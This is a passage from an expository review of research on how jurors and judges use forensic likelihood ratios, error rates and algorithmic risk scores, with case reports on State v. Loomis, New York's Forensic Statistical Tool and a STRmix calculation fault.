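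Ribeiro and colleagues found that people's estimates of how likely it was that the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with accuracy than with the size of the ratio. Higher accuracy also raised their estimates of guilt, while larger ratios had no clear effect on those estimates. The researchers concluded that diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgements.

But Bayes' rule also predicts a steeper rise for the accuracy figures. The table shows the correct answers for a juror who starts from even odds, assuming that examiners are equally accurate on matching and non-matching pairs.

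| Accuracy shown | Correct probability | Likelihood ratio shown | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 83% |
| 63% | 63% | 55 | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 550 | 99.8% |
| 88% | 88% | 5,500 | 99.98% |
| 99% | 99% | 550,000 | 99.9998% |

The correct answers span 49 percentage points for accuracy but only 17 for the ratios. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the trend by weighting the five average answers by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and adding them up, which gave 102 for accuracy and 28 for the ratios. The same calculation on the correct answers gives 123 and 35, so a perfect reasoner would also have looked about three and a half times as sensitive to accuracy as to the ratios. The researchers acknowledge that the accuracy figures and the ratios were not equivalent in strength.

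The average answers are better evidence for diagnostic information. People who read accuracy figures gave an average probability of 74 percent, very close to the 75 percent in the table. Those who read ratios averaged 77 percent, well below the correct 96 percent. But the people who read accuracy figures may have just repeated the figure as the probability. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, and it gives the right answer here only because the table assumes even odds. An experiment that varied the other evidence could show whether people were working out the probability or repeating the figure.

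In Ribeiro and colleagues' second experiment, 499 people read that examiners were either 63 or 99 percent accurate, that the fingerprint had a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million, or both. On average, participants estimated the probability that the print was the defendant's at about 65 percent when told the lower accuracy and 89 percent when told the higher one. Adding the ratio made no significant difference. People who saw the ratio alone gave an average estimate of 84 percent, but those who also read that examiners were 63 percent accurate gave an average of 66 percent.

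It is correct to let the error rate dominate in this way, but Koehler, Chia and Lindsey's participants did not. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the explanations given to participants account for the difference. The earlier participants read a single sentence about human error, while theirs learned how researchers had tested the examiners and what the results were. The size of the error rate may also matter, since an error rate of 37 percent is much more alarming than one error in 50 tests.

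An accuracy figure is less suitable for DNA software than for an examiner who declares a match or no match, because it ignores the size of the likelihood ratio. An expert could instead say how often people who had not contributed to similar test mixtures received a ratio at least as high as the defendant's. Jurors would still hear a simple count, but for very high ratios it would usually be zero, and they would also need to know how many tests were run.

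### Whether a figure gains weight because a machine produced it

To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to give two groups the same finding and error rate, and tell one that a person produced the finding and the other that a program did. Few courtroom experiments have done this. Rogers and VanderPlas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, varied whether a firearms examiner's testimony included a bullet-comparison algorithm, and whether it included photographs and charts. They asked participants about the strength of the evidence, the examiner's credibility and the scientific validity of the method.

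Ratings were high whether or not the examiner had used the algorithm, so an increase from using it would have been hard to detect. Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because an examiner's conclusion is stronger evidence when an algorithm agrees with it. A juror could reasonably be more convinced by the two together without having any special faith in machines.

Other experiments provide little sign that technology by itself impresses jurors. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation. The sophistication of the technology had no effect on people's judgements, but the examiner's experience did. According to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, Schweitzer also found that an examiner's experience influenced jurors more than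 scientific validation of the methods, though it did not seem to affect verdicts. A confident, experienced witness might therefore lend credibility to software that nobody has properly tested, which is a different concern from excessive trust in computers.

Experiments outside the courtroom have found both trust in algorithms and distrust of them. Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm Appreciation*, 2019) found that people often gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

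A defence lawyer who showed jurors one wrong result from a DNA program might therefore damage their trust in it more than the error warranted. But most tasks in these experiments were estimates and forecasts, and people usually had to choose whether to use the advice. A juror instead has to weigh the program's figure against other evidence, after hearing an expert defend it and a lawyer attack it.

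Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. Their volunteers judged how similar two faces were after seeing a decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person. Some thought a computer had made the decision, and others thought a person had. Their judgements shifted towards the decision by about the same amount in both cases, although volunteers said they trusted human identification less.

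### Examiners who see the computer's answer first

Jurors usually hear about a face or fingerprint match from a human examiner, who may already have seen the computer's suggested matches. In a fingerprint search, software ranks candidates from a database, and an examiner compares them with the print from the scene. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) changed the position of the matching print in lists that examiners received as part of their normal work. Its position affected how often examiners missed the match or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print appeared lower down.

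Relying on the ranking is often sensible, because a good search program usually puts the right print near the top. But the examiner's conclusion is then not independent of the program. A laboratory could shuffle the list or hide the scores, but examiners would then have to give every candidate the same attention, which would take longer and might cause other mistakes.

In Howard and colleagues' experiment, seeing a decision changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones. Volunteers who had seen "same person" accepted weaker resemblance, which helped when the decision was right and caused errors when it was wrong. The volunteers were not trained examiners, so the effect might be smaller or larger in casework.

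A court can greatly overestimate the value of an examiner's second opinion if it ignores the influence of the program's answer. Suppose a program wrongly matches one innocent person in 100, and an examiner working alone would make the same mistake equally often. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one innocent person in 10,000. If the examiner sees the program's answer first and accepts half of its false matches, both will be wrong about one in 200. If neither ever misses a true match, their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 200 instead of 10,000. A court therefore can't easily judge how much weight to give an examiner's confirmation unless it knows whether he made his own comparison before seeing the program's result.

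### Cross-examination, instructions and opposing experts

Cross-examination can lead jurors to give more weight to an examiner's error rate. In the second study by Crozier and colleagues, some versions of the transcript included a defence lawyer questioning the examiner. According to the abstract of *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, this significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record, while examiners with perfect records withstood the questioning better. The questioning therefore helped participants distinguish between examiners rather than just making them distrust forensic evidence. In a real trial, however, a lawyer can ask about an examiner's test results only if the laboratory has disclosed them.

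Judicial instructions have had mixed results. In Garrett and colleagues' experiment, instructions that included an error rate reduced guilty votes for an unqualified fingerprint match. In another experiment, specialised jury instructions had no effect, but an informational video about forensic science helped people recognise poor testimony. Viewers rated a poor expert about half a standard deviation less credible than a good one, a moderate difference, while people who had not seen the video rated the two alike. The video did not change verdicts, so its practical value is uncertain.

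Rules about what experts may say might have little effect on jurors either. Springer, writing for a US research centre on forensic statistics, describes an experiment in which the expert's testimony violated up to five of the Justice Department's guidelines on language. Verdicts differed only between testimony with no violations and testimony with four or five. The number of violations didn't significantly affect ratings of the expert's credibility or the strength of the evidence. A judge therefore can't count on jurors to notice one or two overstatements, so it is more important for the judge or the opposing lawyer to correct them.

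Some proposals remain largely untested. Koehler wants courts to require experts to say "reported match", to remind jurors that a laboratory could be wrong. He also wants experts to include the error rate in the likelihood ratio. The 1995 experiments support giving jurors a combined figure, but they did not test whether the word "reported" changes how people think about a match.

An opposing expert can explain a weakness that jurors would probably miss. Kaye and colleagues studied how jurors respond to such an expert in an unusually realistic mock trial. In the study, 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware watched a 70-minute video of a bank robbery trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. The evidence included mitochondrial DNA from two hairs in the robber's sweatshirt. People inherit this type of DNA from their mothers.

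An FBI analyst testified that only one Caucasian man in 5,072 would match the hairs, so the test would exclude more than 99.98 percent of Caucasians. He agreed that about six white men in the area would match. A geneticist for the defence pointed out that the FBI does not exclude a person whose DNA differs at only one position. Nine profiles in the FBI's database differed from the hairs in this way, so the correct rate was 10 in 5,072. At that rate, about 57 local men could have left the hairs. Her correction reduced the likelihood ratio from 5,072 to about 507.

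Most jurors accepted her criticism, and the FBI's percentage did not overwhelm them. But many also agreed with the defence lawyer that a match shared by dozens of men was worthless, although even the corrected figure ruled out all but about one in 500 of the area's roughly 29,000 white men. This mistake was more common than the prosecutor's fallacy. The video included experts for both sides, so the trial cannot show how the same jurors would have judged the evidence without the geneticist. Her testimony, as well as the lawyer's argument, may have led some of them to discount the DNA too much.

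## Judges and risk scores: experiments and court records

Judges who set bail often have much less help than the mock jurors in Delaware, who heard from an expert on each side before deciding how much the DNA evidence was worth. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where the judge makes the first release decision from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge looks up and, in some cases, a risk score.

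### From points to a label

The score in Utah is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. Its designers used past cases to find which facts about defendants were associated with missed court dates and new arrests. They chose age and eight items of criminal history. A formula weights these facts and produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, so the same defendant could get different recommendations in two counties.

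*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies a similar tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. A defendant gets between 0 and 73 points for the risk of missing court and between 0 and 30 for the risk of a new arrest. The tool groups the points into two scores from 1 to 6, and a 6 for new arrests always leads to a recommendation to detain. Two defendants with almost the same record can therefore get opposite recommendations if they are one point apart.

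COMPAS, a commercial tool that some courts use at sentencing, ranks people against a reference group. A score from 1 to 10 shows which tenth of the group a person falls into, and scores from 8 to 10 usually count as "high risk". About 30 percent of the reference group is therefore labeled high risk, however many of them reoffend. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in the group are later arrested again. Even if COMPAS ranked everyone perfectly, it would label 300 people high risk, and only a third of them would be arrested again.

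Defendants labelled high risk can have a lower rearrest rate than a judge might guess. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2016 and found that 61 percent of the people marked as likely to reoffend had a new arrest within two years. For violent crime, the figure was 20 percent. In Utah, between 16 and 24 percent of the defendants whom the PSA system advised against releasing without bail had a new arrest within two years, depending on the judge's decision and whether the judge saw the score. Among those it recommended for release without bail, the range was 10 to 15 percent. These rates probably understate the risk on release, because some defendants spent part of the two years in jail.

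Judges may not learn how often people with a given score missed court or were arrested again. According to Imai and colleagues, the PSA report lists the scores, the nine facts, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges see the two scores, the recommendation and the facts that went into them. Neither description includes those rates. Without them, judges have to guess the rate for a score of "5 out of 6", and their guesses may differ widely.

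The PSA seems to rank people roughly in order of risk. Advancing Pretrial, a website about the tool, lists validation studies in which people with higher scores more often missed court or were arrested again. But a tool can rank people correctly and still overstate every person's risk.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Failure rates are harder to check than the output of DNA software, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released.

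Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants its top score and predicts that 45 percent of them would fail if released, by missing court or being arrested again. Judges release 600 of them, and 180, or 30 percent, fail. The tool's prediction could still be correct for the whole group, because the judges may have detained the defendants most likely to fail. The rate for all 1,000 would be 18 percent if none of the 400 detained defendants would have failed, and 58 percent if all of them would have. It would be 45 percent if 270 of them would have failed.

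The range widens as judges detain more people. If they had released only 100 defendants and 30 had failed, the correct rate could be anywhere from 3 to 93 percent. If every judge followed a recommendation to detain everyone with the top score, the predicted rate of 45 percent could not be checked, even though it is not extreme, because there would be no outcomes to compare it with.

Angelova and colleagues narrow the range by comparing strict and lenient judges. The city assigns judges to cases roughly at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. For example, if judges who release 60 percent of top-scoring defendants see 30 percent of them fail, and judges who release 80 percent see 34 percent fail, extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a failure rate of 38 percent. This estimate would be too low if the defendants whom even lenient judges detain are much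 more dangerous than the trend suggests. Without an assumption of this kind, using only best-case and worst-case guesses about detained defendants, the researchers could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

A judge needs more than a correct failure rate to decide whether to intervene. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but not how much an intervention would help. Two defendants may each have a 30 percent chance of a new arrest without cash bail. If bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10 percent and leave the second's unchanged, the judge has a reason to set it only for the first.

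### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for most defendants with low or moderate scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that judges changed how they set bail, but that releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. In non-rural counties, the release rate fell from about 70 percent in January 2010 to 55 percent in January 2016, according to a passage quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Other things also changed over those six years, so the drop doesn't establish that the scores increased detention, but it does show that requiring judges to consider them doesn't guarantee a higher release rate.

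The recommendation attached to a score can matter more than the score itself. Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. *Algorithmic Help*, a research summary by Plausibly Exogenous (2023), explains that from that month they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. This change let researchers separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. If 50 of 100 such defendants would otherwise have received lenient terms, that increase would raise the number to between 65 and 70.

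This is compatible with Stevenson's small overall effect, because Albright's estimate applies only to marginal cases. It also complicates the idea of over-reliance, because judges may follow a tool without believing it. The judges had no new information about risk, so they had no statistical reason to change their decisions. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to a judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him.

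Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges in competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the share of defendants who missed court or had a new arrest changed little. A new opinion of the algorithm's accuracy would not easily explain such a brief change.

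Virginia judges receive risk scores at sentencing, where they can also consider punishment, remorse and other matters unrelated to prediction. In a 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), reports no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

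Judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways, which suggests that they had other aims. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. Youth raises a risk score, but many judges regard it as a reason for mercy, so a judge may fully accept the tool's prediction and still give a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than it recommends.

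### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to separate the effect of the scores from everything else that changed. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by having court staff give the judge the PSA scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data on 1,891 people, using only each person's first case in the study. They found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

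The judge usually chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. Ben-Michael and colleagues report counts in a 2024 preprint that show some decisions changed even though the average barely changed.

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
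| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge set cash bail about equally often with and without the tool, but agreed with its recommendation more often after seeing it. The tool therefore changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether these choices were better. They counted two kinds of error. A judge could give a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again, or require cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Court records show the first error but not the second, so the researchers relied on the random assignment.

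Let F be the share of cases with the first error, C the share with cash bail, and P the share of defendants who would have a new arrest if everyone got a signature bond. A share F of all defendants got a signature bond and had a new arrest, so P − F must have received cash bail correctly. The remaining cash bail decisions, C − (P − F), were unnecessary. Adding the two errors gives

total error = F + C − (P − F) = 2F + C − P

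Nobody knows P, but it should be about the same in two randomly chosen groups, so subtracting one group's error from the other's cancels it.

In the 2020 data, the first error occurred in 211 of 943 cases without the tool and 202 of 948 with it. By the formula, total error was about 1.7 percentage points lower when the judge saw the tool's output, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. The early data therefore rule out a large benefit, but not a modest benefit or a modest harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method, and also found no significant improvement.

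Another reason for caution is that the same judge handled cases with and without the tool. The judge may have learned from the scored cases to judge the others differently, which would hide some of the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen, and used only first arrests partly to make the assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to examine how judges' biases could change the Dane County estimates. It presents its results as an illustration based on interim data. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's separate final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

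The newer Utah trial is larger, with 9,855 first arrests, and the tool had a clearer effect there. Counts published by Imai and colleagues in 2026 show that judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the PSA, and 23.6 percent when they did. With nearly 5,000 defendants in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Combining the published rates shows that about 16 percent of defendants were arrested again when judges did not see the PSA, and 17 percent when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges who saw the PSA thus released more people without a clear increase in arrests, although a rise of one or two points is still possible.

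Judges in the two trials departed from the PSA's recommendations in opposite directions, toward leniency in Dane County and toward strictness in Utah. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and the judge set it in about 25 percent. In Utah, judges set cash bail where the PSA recommended release in 53 percent of all cases when they did not have the tool, and in 46 percent when they did. Local practice apparently still influenced judges strongly in both places, even after they saw the score.

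### Whether overrides help

Frequent overrides might mean that judges notice things the tool leaves out. Angelova and colleagues tested this with 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city. Judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations overall, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain. The recommendations still affected judges' decisions, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where the advice changed from release to detain.

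A judge who overrides the tool may want to release more people than its designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what share would have failed if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. If 18 percent of the people the judge released failed, and the estimate for the algorithm was 15 percent, the judge's choices had raised the failure rate by 3 percentage points.

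By this measure, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion led to 24 more failures per 1,000 people released. The version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90-10 split.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded histories, but they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse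 and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

The study estimates that about one judge in ten adds something useful by overriding the tool, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify which judges should be allowed to do so. Its conclusions also depend on the extrapolation to detained defendants and on the assumption that judges aim only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. This assumption is more reasonable here than it would be at sentencing, because the city's law limits bail judges to that aim and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests.

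The Dane County results seem to contradict these findings, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. They prefer the judge's decisions to the tool's if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Recommendations from Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, also did worse than the judge. But these comparisons take the PSA's advice as it stands, which is harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges and still give worse advice if its cut-off is too low. The PSA might have done better if the county had changed its rules so that the tool recommended cash bail as rarely as the judge set it.

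Judges are also an inconsistent standard for comparison. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules based on facts such as age and earlier warrants could reproduce most of the decisions, but different magistrates seemed to follow different rules. Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. In a sample of decisions that no simple rule explained, the researchers found errors in the data, charges in other counties or details from the hearing. An override can therefore be valuable when the judge knows that the tool's input is wrong or incomplete.

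The field studies show little sign that judges generally defer to risk scores. Judges follow the scores more when an explicit recommendation protects them from blame, and less when the advice conflicts with local habits or their own idea of a just sentence. In the one city where researchers could measure the value of overrides across many judges, most overrides did not help. That is a reason to question judges' confidence in their overrides, but it doesn't show that the failure rate behind any particular score is correct.

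### Experiments with judges and lay advisers

Researchers can give every judge the same case in an experiment, but not in a study of court records. In 2020 Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges a description of a drug offender. They varied whether he was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judges received risk information. The information made judges more likely to choose incarceration for the poor defendant and less likely to choose it for the affluent one.

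The same figure thus pushed decisions in opposite directions. Possibly, judges without a score consider how much a person is to blame, and hardship may reduce blame. A risk score may lead them to think about future crime instead and to see poverty as a sign of danger. If so, even an accurate score could increase unequal treatment. But the judges were responding to a written case, and their decisions had no real consequences, so the size of the effect in real courtrooms is uncertain.

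Lay people who predict reoffending also make limited use of algorithmic advice. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, participants in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice. This figure may understate the advice's influence, because participants had no reason to change predictions that already agreed with it. If, for example, they had already agreed with the algorithm in 70 of 100 cases, 7 changes would be nearly a quarter of the 30 disagreements.

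In another 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. *Man and machine* also reports that the advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but that its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. As in the result with real judges, the same score may influence people's decisions differently depending on the defendant.

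### The warnings in State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin case concerned whether a court could use a score that the defendant could not check. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

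The developer of COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, as developers of DNA software have also done with theirs. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the tool weighted his answers. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence.

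A defendant who finds a conviction listed by mistake in his record can ask for a correction, but if the record is right and the formula gives it three times the weight it deserves, he has no way to find out. Even if he knew the formula, he would also need data on what happened to people with similar scores.

The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports that include the scores must carry written warnings that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings also cover studies that question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and the need to keep updating it as populations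 change.

It is hard to know whether a judge has obeyed these limits. The judge in Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody can observe what he would have done without the score. In Virginia, scores affected sentences on average even though judges were free to ignore them, so a judge's own account is weak evidence that a score had no influence.

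The warnings also give judges little numerical information. According to a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, they do not convey how serious the criticisms of COMPAS are. A judge who reads that some studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a high score by a tenth or ignore it entirely. A more useful warning would give the share of people with that score who reoffended, the number of people behind that figure, and how many of them were in custody for much of the follow-up period.

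None of the field studies in Kentucky, Virginia, Wisconsin or Utah tested such warnings. The closest evidence comes from the mock-jury experiments, where stated error rates and special instructions had mixed effects. Judges might respond differently, since they have legal training and see many scores. Wisconsin could test this by using case numbers, as Dane County did, to choose which reports include a failure rate alongside the standard warnings, then comparing the sentences judges impose.

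## Case reports: what examination of the software revealed

Loomis never saw the formula behind his risk score. In a few other cases, outsiders examined the software that produced a figure, or at least the records the figure was supposed to be based on.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

Police found two guns behind a refrigerator in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. New York City's crime laboratory compared his DNA with mixtures from the guns, using a program it had developed, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. The article describes the mixture from the first gun as "156 times more likely than not" to contain Johnson's DNA, which is the prosecutor's fallacy.

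The laboratory had used FST since 2011 and refused to show defence lawyers the source code. ProPublica reports that the state scientists who recommended the program in 2010 had not seen the code either. The defence lawyer Clinton Hughes tried to get around the refusal by building his own program to do the same calculations and running it on the laboratory's test mixtures. The two programs often agreed but sometimes did not, and Hughes's team could not work out why, according to an account published by CSAFE, a US research centre on forensic statistics.

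In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant to Johnson's case, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She was the first judge to make the laboratory hand it over, and her order barred the defence from sharing it.

The defence's reviewers found a step in FST that the laboratory had not disclosed. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) explains that, at each DNA location, the program adds up the population frequencies of all the alleles in the evidence. If the total reaches 97 percent in any one of four reference populations, the program drops that location from the calculation, and the results do not show that it has done so.

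The laboratory had added the step to fix a mathematical fault it discovered just after it began using FST. Adele Mitchell, who helped develop the program, explained the fault in another case, described in FindLaw's *United States v. Jones*. Two statistical adjustments could together produce a negative likelihood ratio at such a location, which is impossible. She testified that the laboratory considered these locations uninformative because virtually anyone could have contributed to them.

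That is not true for everyone. If the alleles in the mixture make up 97 percent of those in the population, then 1 − 0.97², or about 6 percent of people, carry at least one allele that the mixture doesn't show. For a suspect in that 6 percent, the location is evidence in his favour, and FST discards it. FST also discards the location if the total reaches 97 percent in any one population, even if it is lower in the suspect's own. If it is 90 percent there, about 19 percent of people in that population carry an allele missing from the mixture.

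The laboratory called the reviewers' criticisms stylistic. In a 2017 affidavit, one of its officials said that the laboratory did not have to report the change to the state commission that had approved FST, because the change had not affected the program's methodology. The laboratory had done a "performance check" of the new version but not another full validation study.

Matthews and colleagues tested the laboratory's claim by running FST on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study, with the step switched on and off. The program dropped at least one location in 104 of the mixtures, or 24 percent. The verbal category of the result changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with true contributors. Three correct inclusions became false exclusions, and one false exclusion became a correct inclusion.

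Matthews and colleagues chose 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 non-contributors. In five of these 28,000 comparisons, the ratio was above one only with the step, and in five others it was above one only without it, so there were 23 false inclusions either way. Of the comparisons whose verbal category changed, 73 moved toward exclusion and 43 toward inclusion. The researchers conclude that the step skewed results toward false inclusion. Their plots of the ratios show this skew, but these counts, from their appendix, support it less clearly. About 99 percent of the non-contributors were in the strongest category of exclusion with or without the step.

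The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) describes the flaw as tending to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. These counts don't support that strong a claim, and the laboratory was probably right that the step had little effect on its overall error rate. But a low overall rate doesn't help a defendant whose own result changed. He could not have known that the program had dropped a location, and his expert could not have raised it in court.

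Mitchell also testified that no location had reached the 97 percent limit during validation. That is hard to reconcile with the 104 affected mixtures, unless she meant that no impossible ratio had appeared. In Jones, the prosecution relied on a ratio of 1,340 for DNA on a glove. The judges cited the false-positive rate of 0.03 percent that the laboratory had measured in the validation study, before it changed the program.

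The review came too late to make much difference to Johnson, who pleaded guilty and received 28 months, most of which he had already served. By January 2017 the laboratory had replaced FST with STRmix, citing new FBI standards. That October, Caproni lifted her order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code, which allowed Matthews and colleagues to run their tests. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases.

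Most judges continued to accept FST's results. A federal appeals court upheld their use in *Jones* in 2020. Judge Mark Dwyer, who excluded FST evidence in several cases, acknowledges in *People v. Thompson* (FindLaw) that the overwhelming majority of New York trial judges disagreed with him. The dispute was still going on in 2022, when Matthews and a fellow reviewer, Nathaniel Adams, testified at a hearing in *People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023). The case concerned a 1980 killing, and FST had calculated a ratio of 476 million from 19 trillionths of a gram of DNA.

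### STRmix and its fault log

A faulty STRmix calculation came to light without a court order. In December 2014 Queensland's health department, which ran the state's forensic laboratory, raised a case with the program's developers in South Australia. They issued a corrected version within a week, according to a statement by STRmix (2016).

The fault affected only mixtures that the analyst had assigned to three or four people. These had to include the suspect, an assumed contributor such as the complainant, and at least one unknown person who could have the same profile as the assumed contributor. This could happen when an analyst allowed for a third person even though the complainant and the suspect explained all the clear peaks. The developers had thought this combination unlikely and had not specifically tested it.

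The *Courier-Mail*, a Queensland newspaper, reported in 2015 that the fault had affected 60 cases in the state. The developers say that its article contained factual errors. Their own figures come from elsewhere. South Australia's laboratory found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000, or one in 1,100. It reissued five reports containing six likelihood ratios, which the developers give as logarithms. Converted to ordinary numbers, they are:

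| Original ratio | Corrected ratio | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/13 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 13 million | 500,000 | 25 |
| 16 billion | 2 billion | 8 |

Part of each change is due to chance, because STRmix uses random sampling. The developers had said that the fault could shift a ratio in either direction, but in all 15 South Australian calculations the correction favoured the defendant. With so few cases this might be a coincidence, though the chance of all 15 moving in the same direction is only about one in 16,000 if both directions are equally likely.

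Most of the corrections would have mattered little in court. A ratio of 500,000 is still strong evidence, and the error chances discussed earlier would often matter more than the difference between 2 billion and 16 billion. Corrections to the smallest ratios matter more, because changing a 2 to a 1 removes all the support the figure gave the prosecution.

New Zealand's forensic laboratory found that seven of about 3,700 profiles, or one in 530, needed further review. The evidence became weaker in all seven, but the laboratory judged that the changes were not significant and reissued no reports. Its rate was about twice South Australia's, although New Zealand counted profiles, whereas South Australia counted calculations. The developers say the rate depends on how each laboratory works. A laboratory whose analysts often allow for an extra contributor will trigger the fault more often, so neither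 rate can be applied to Queensland.

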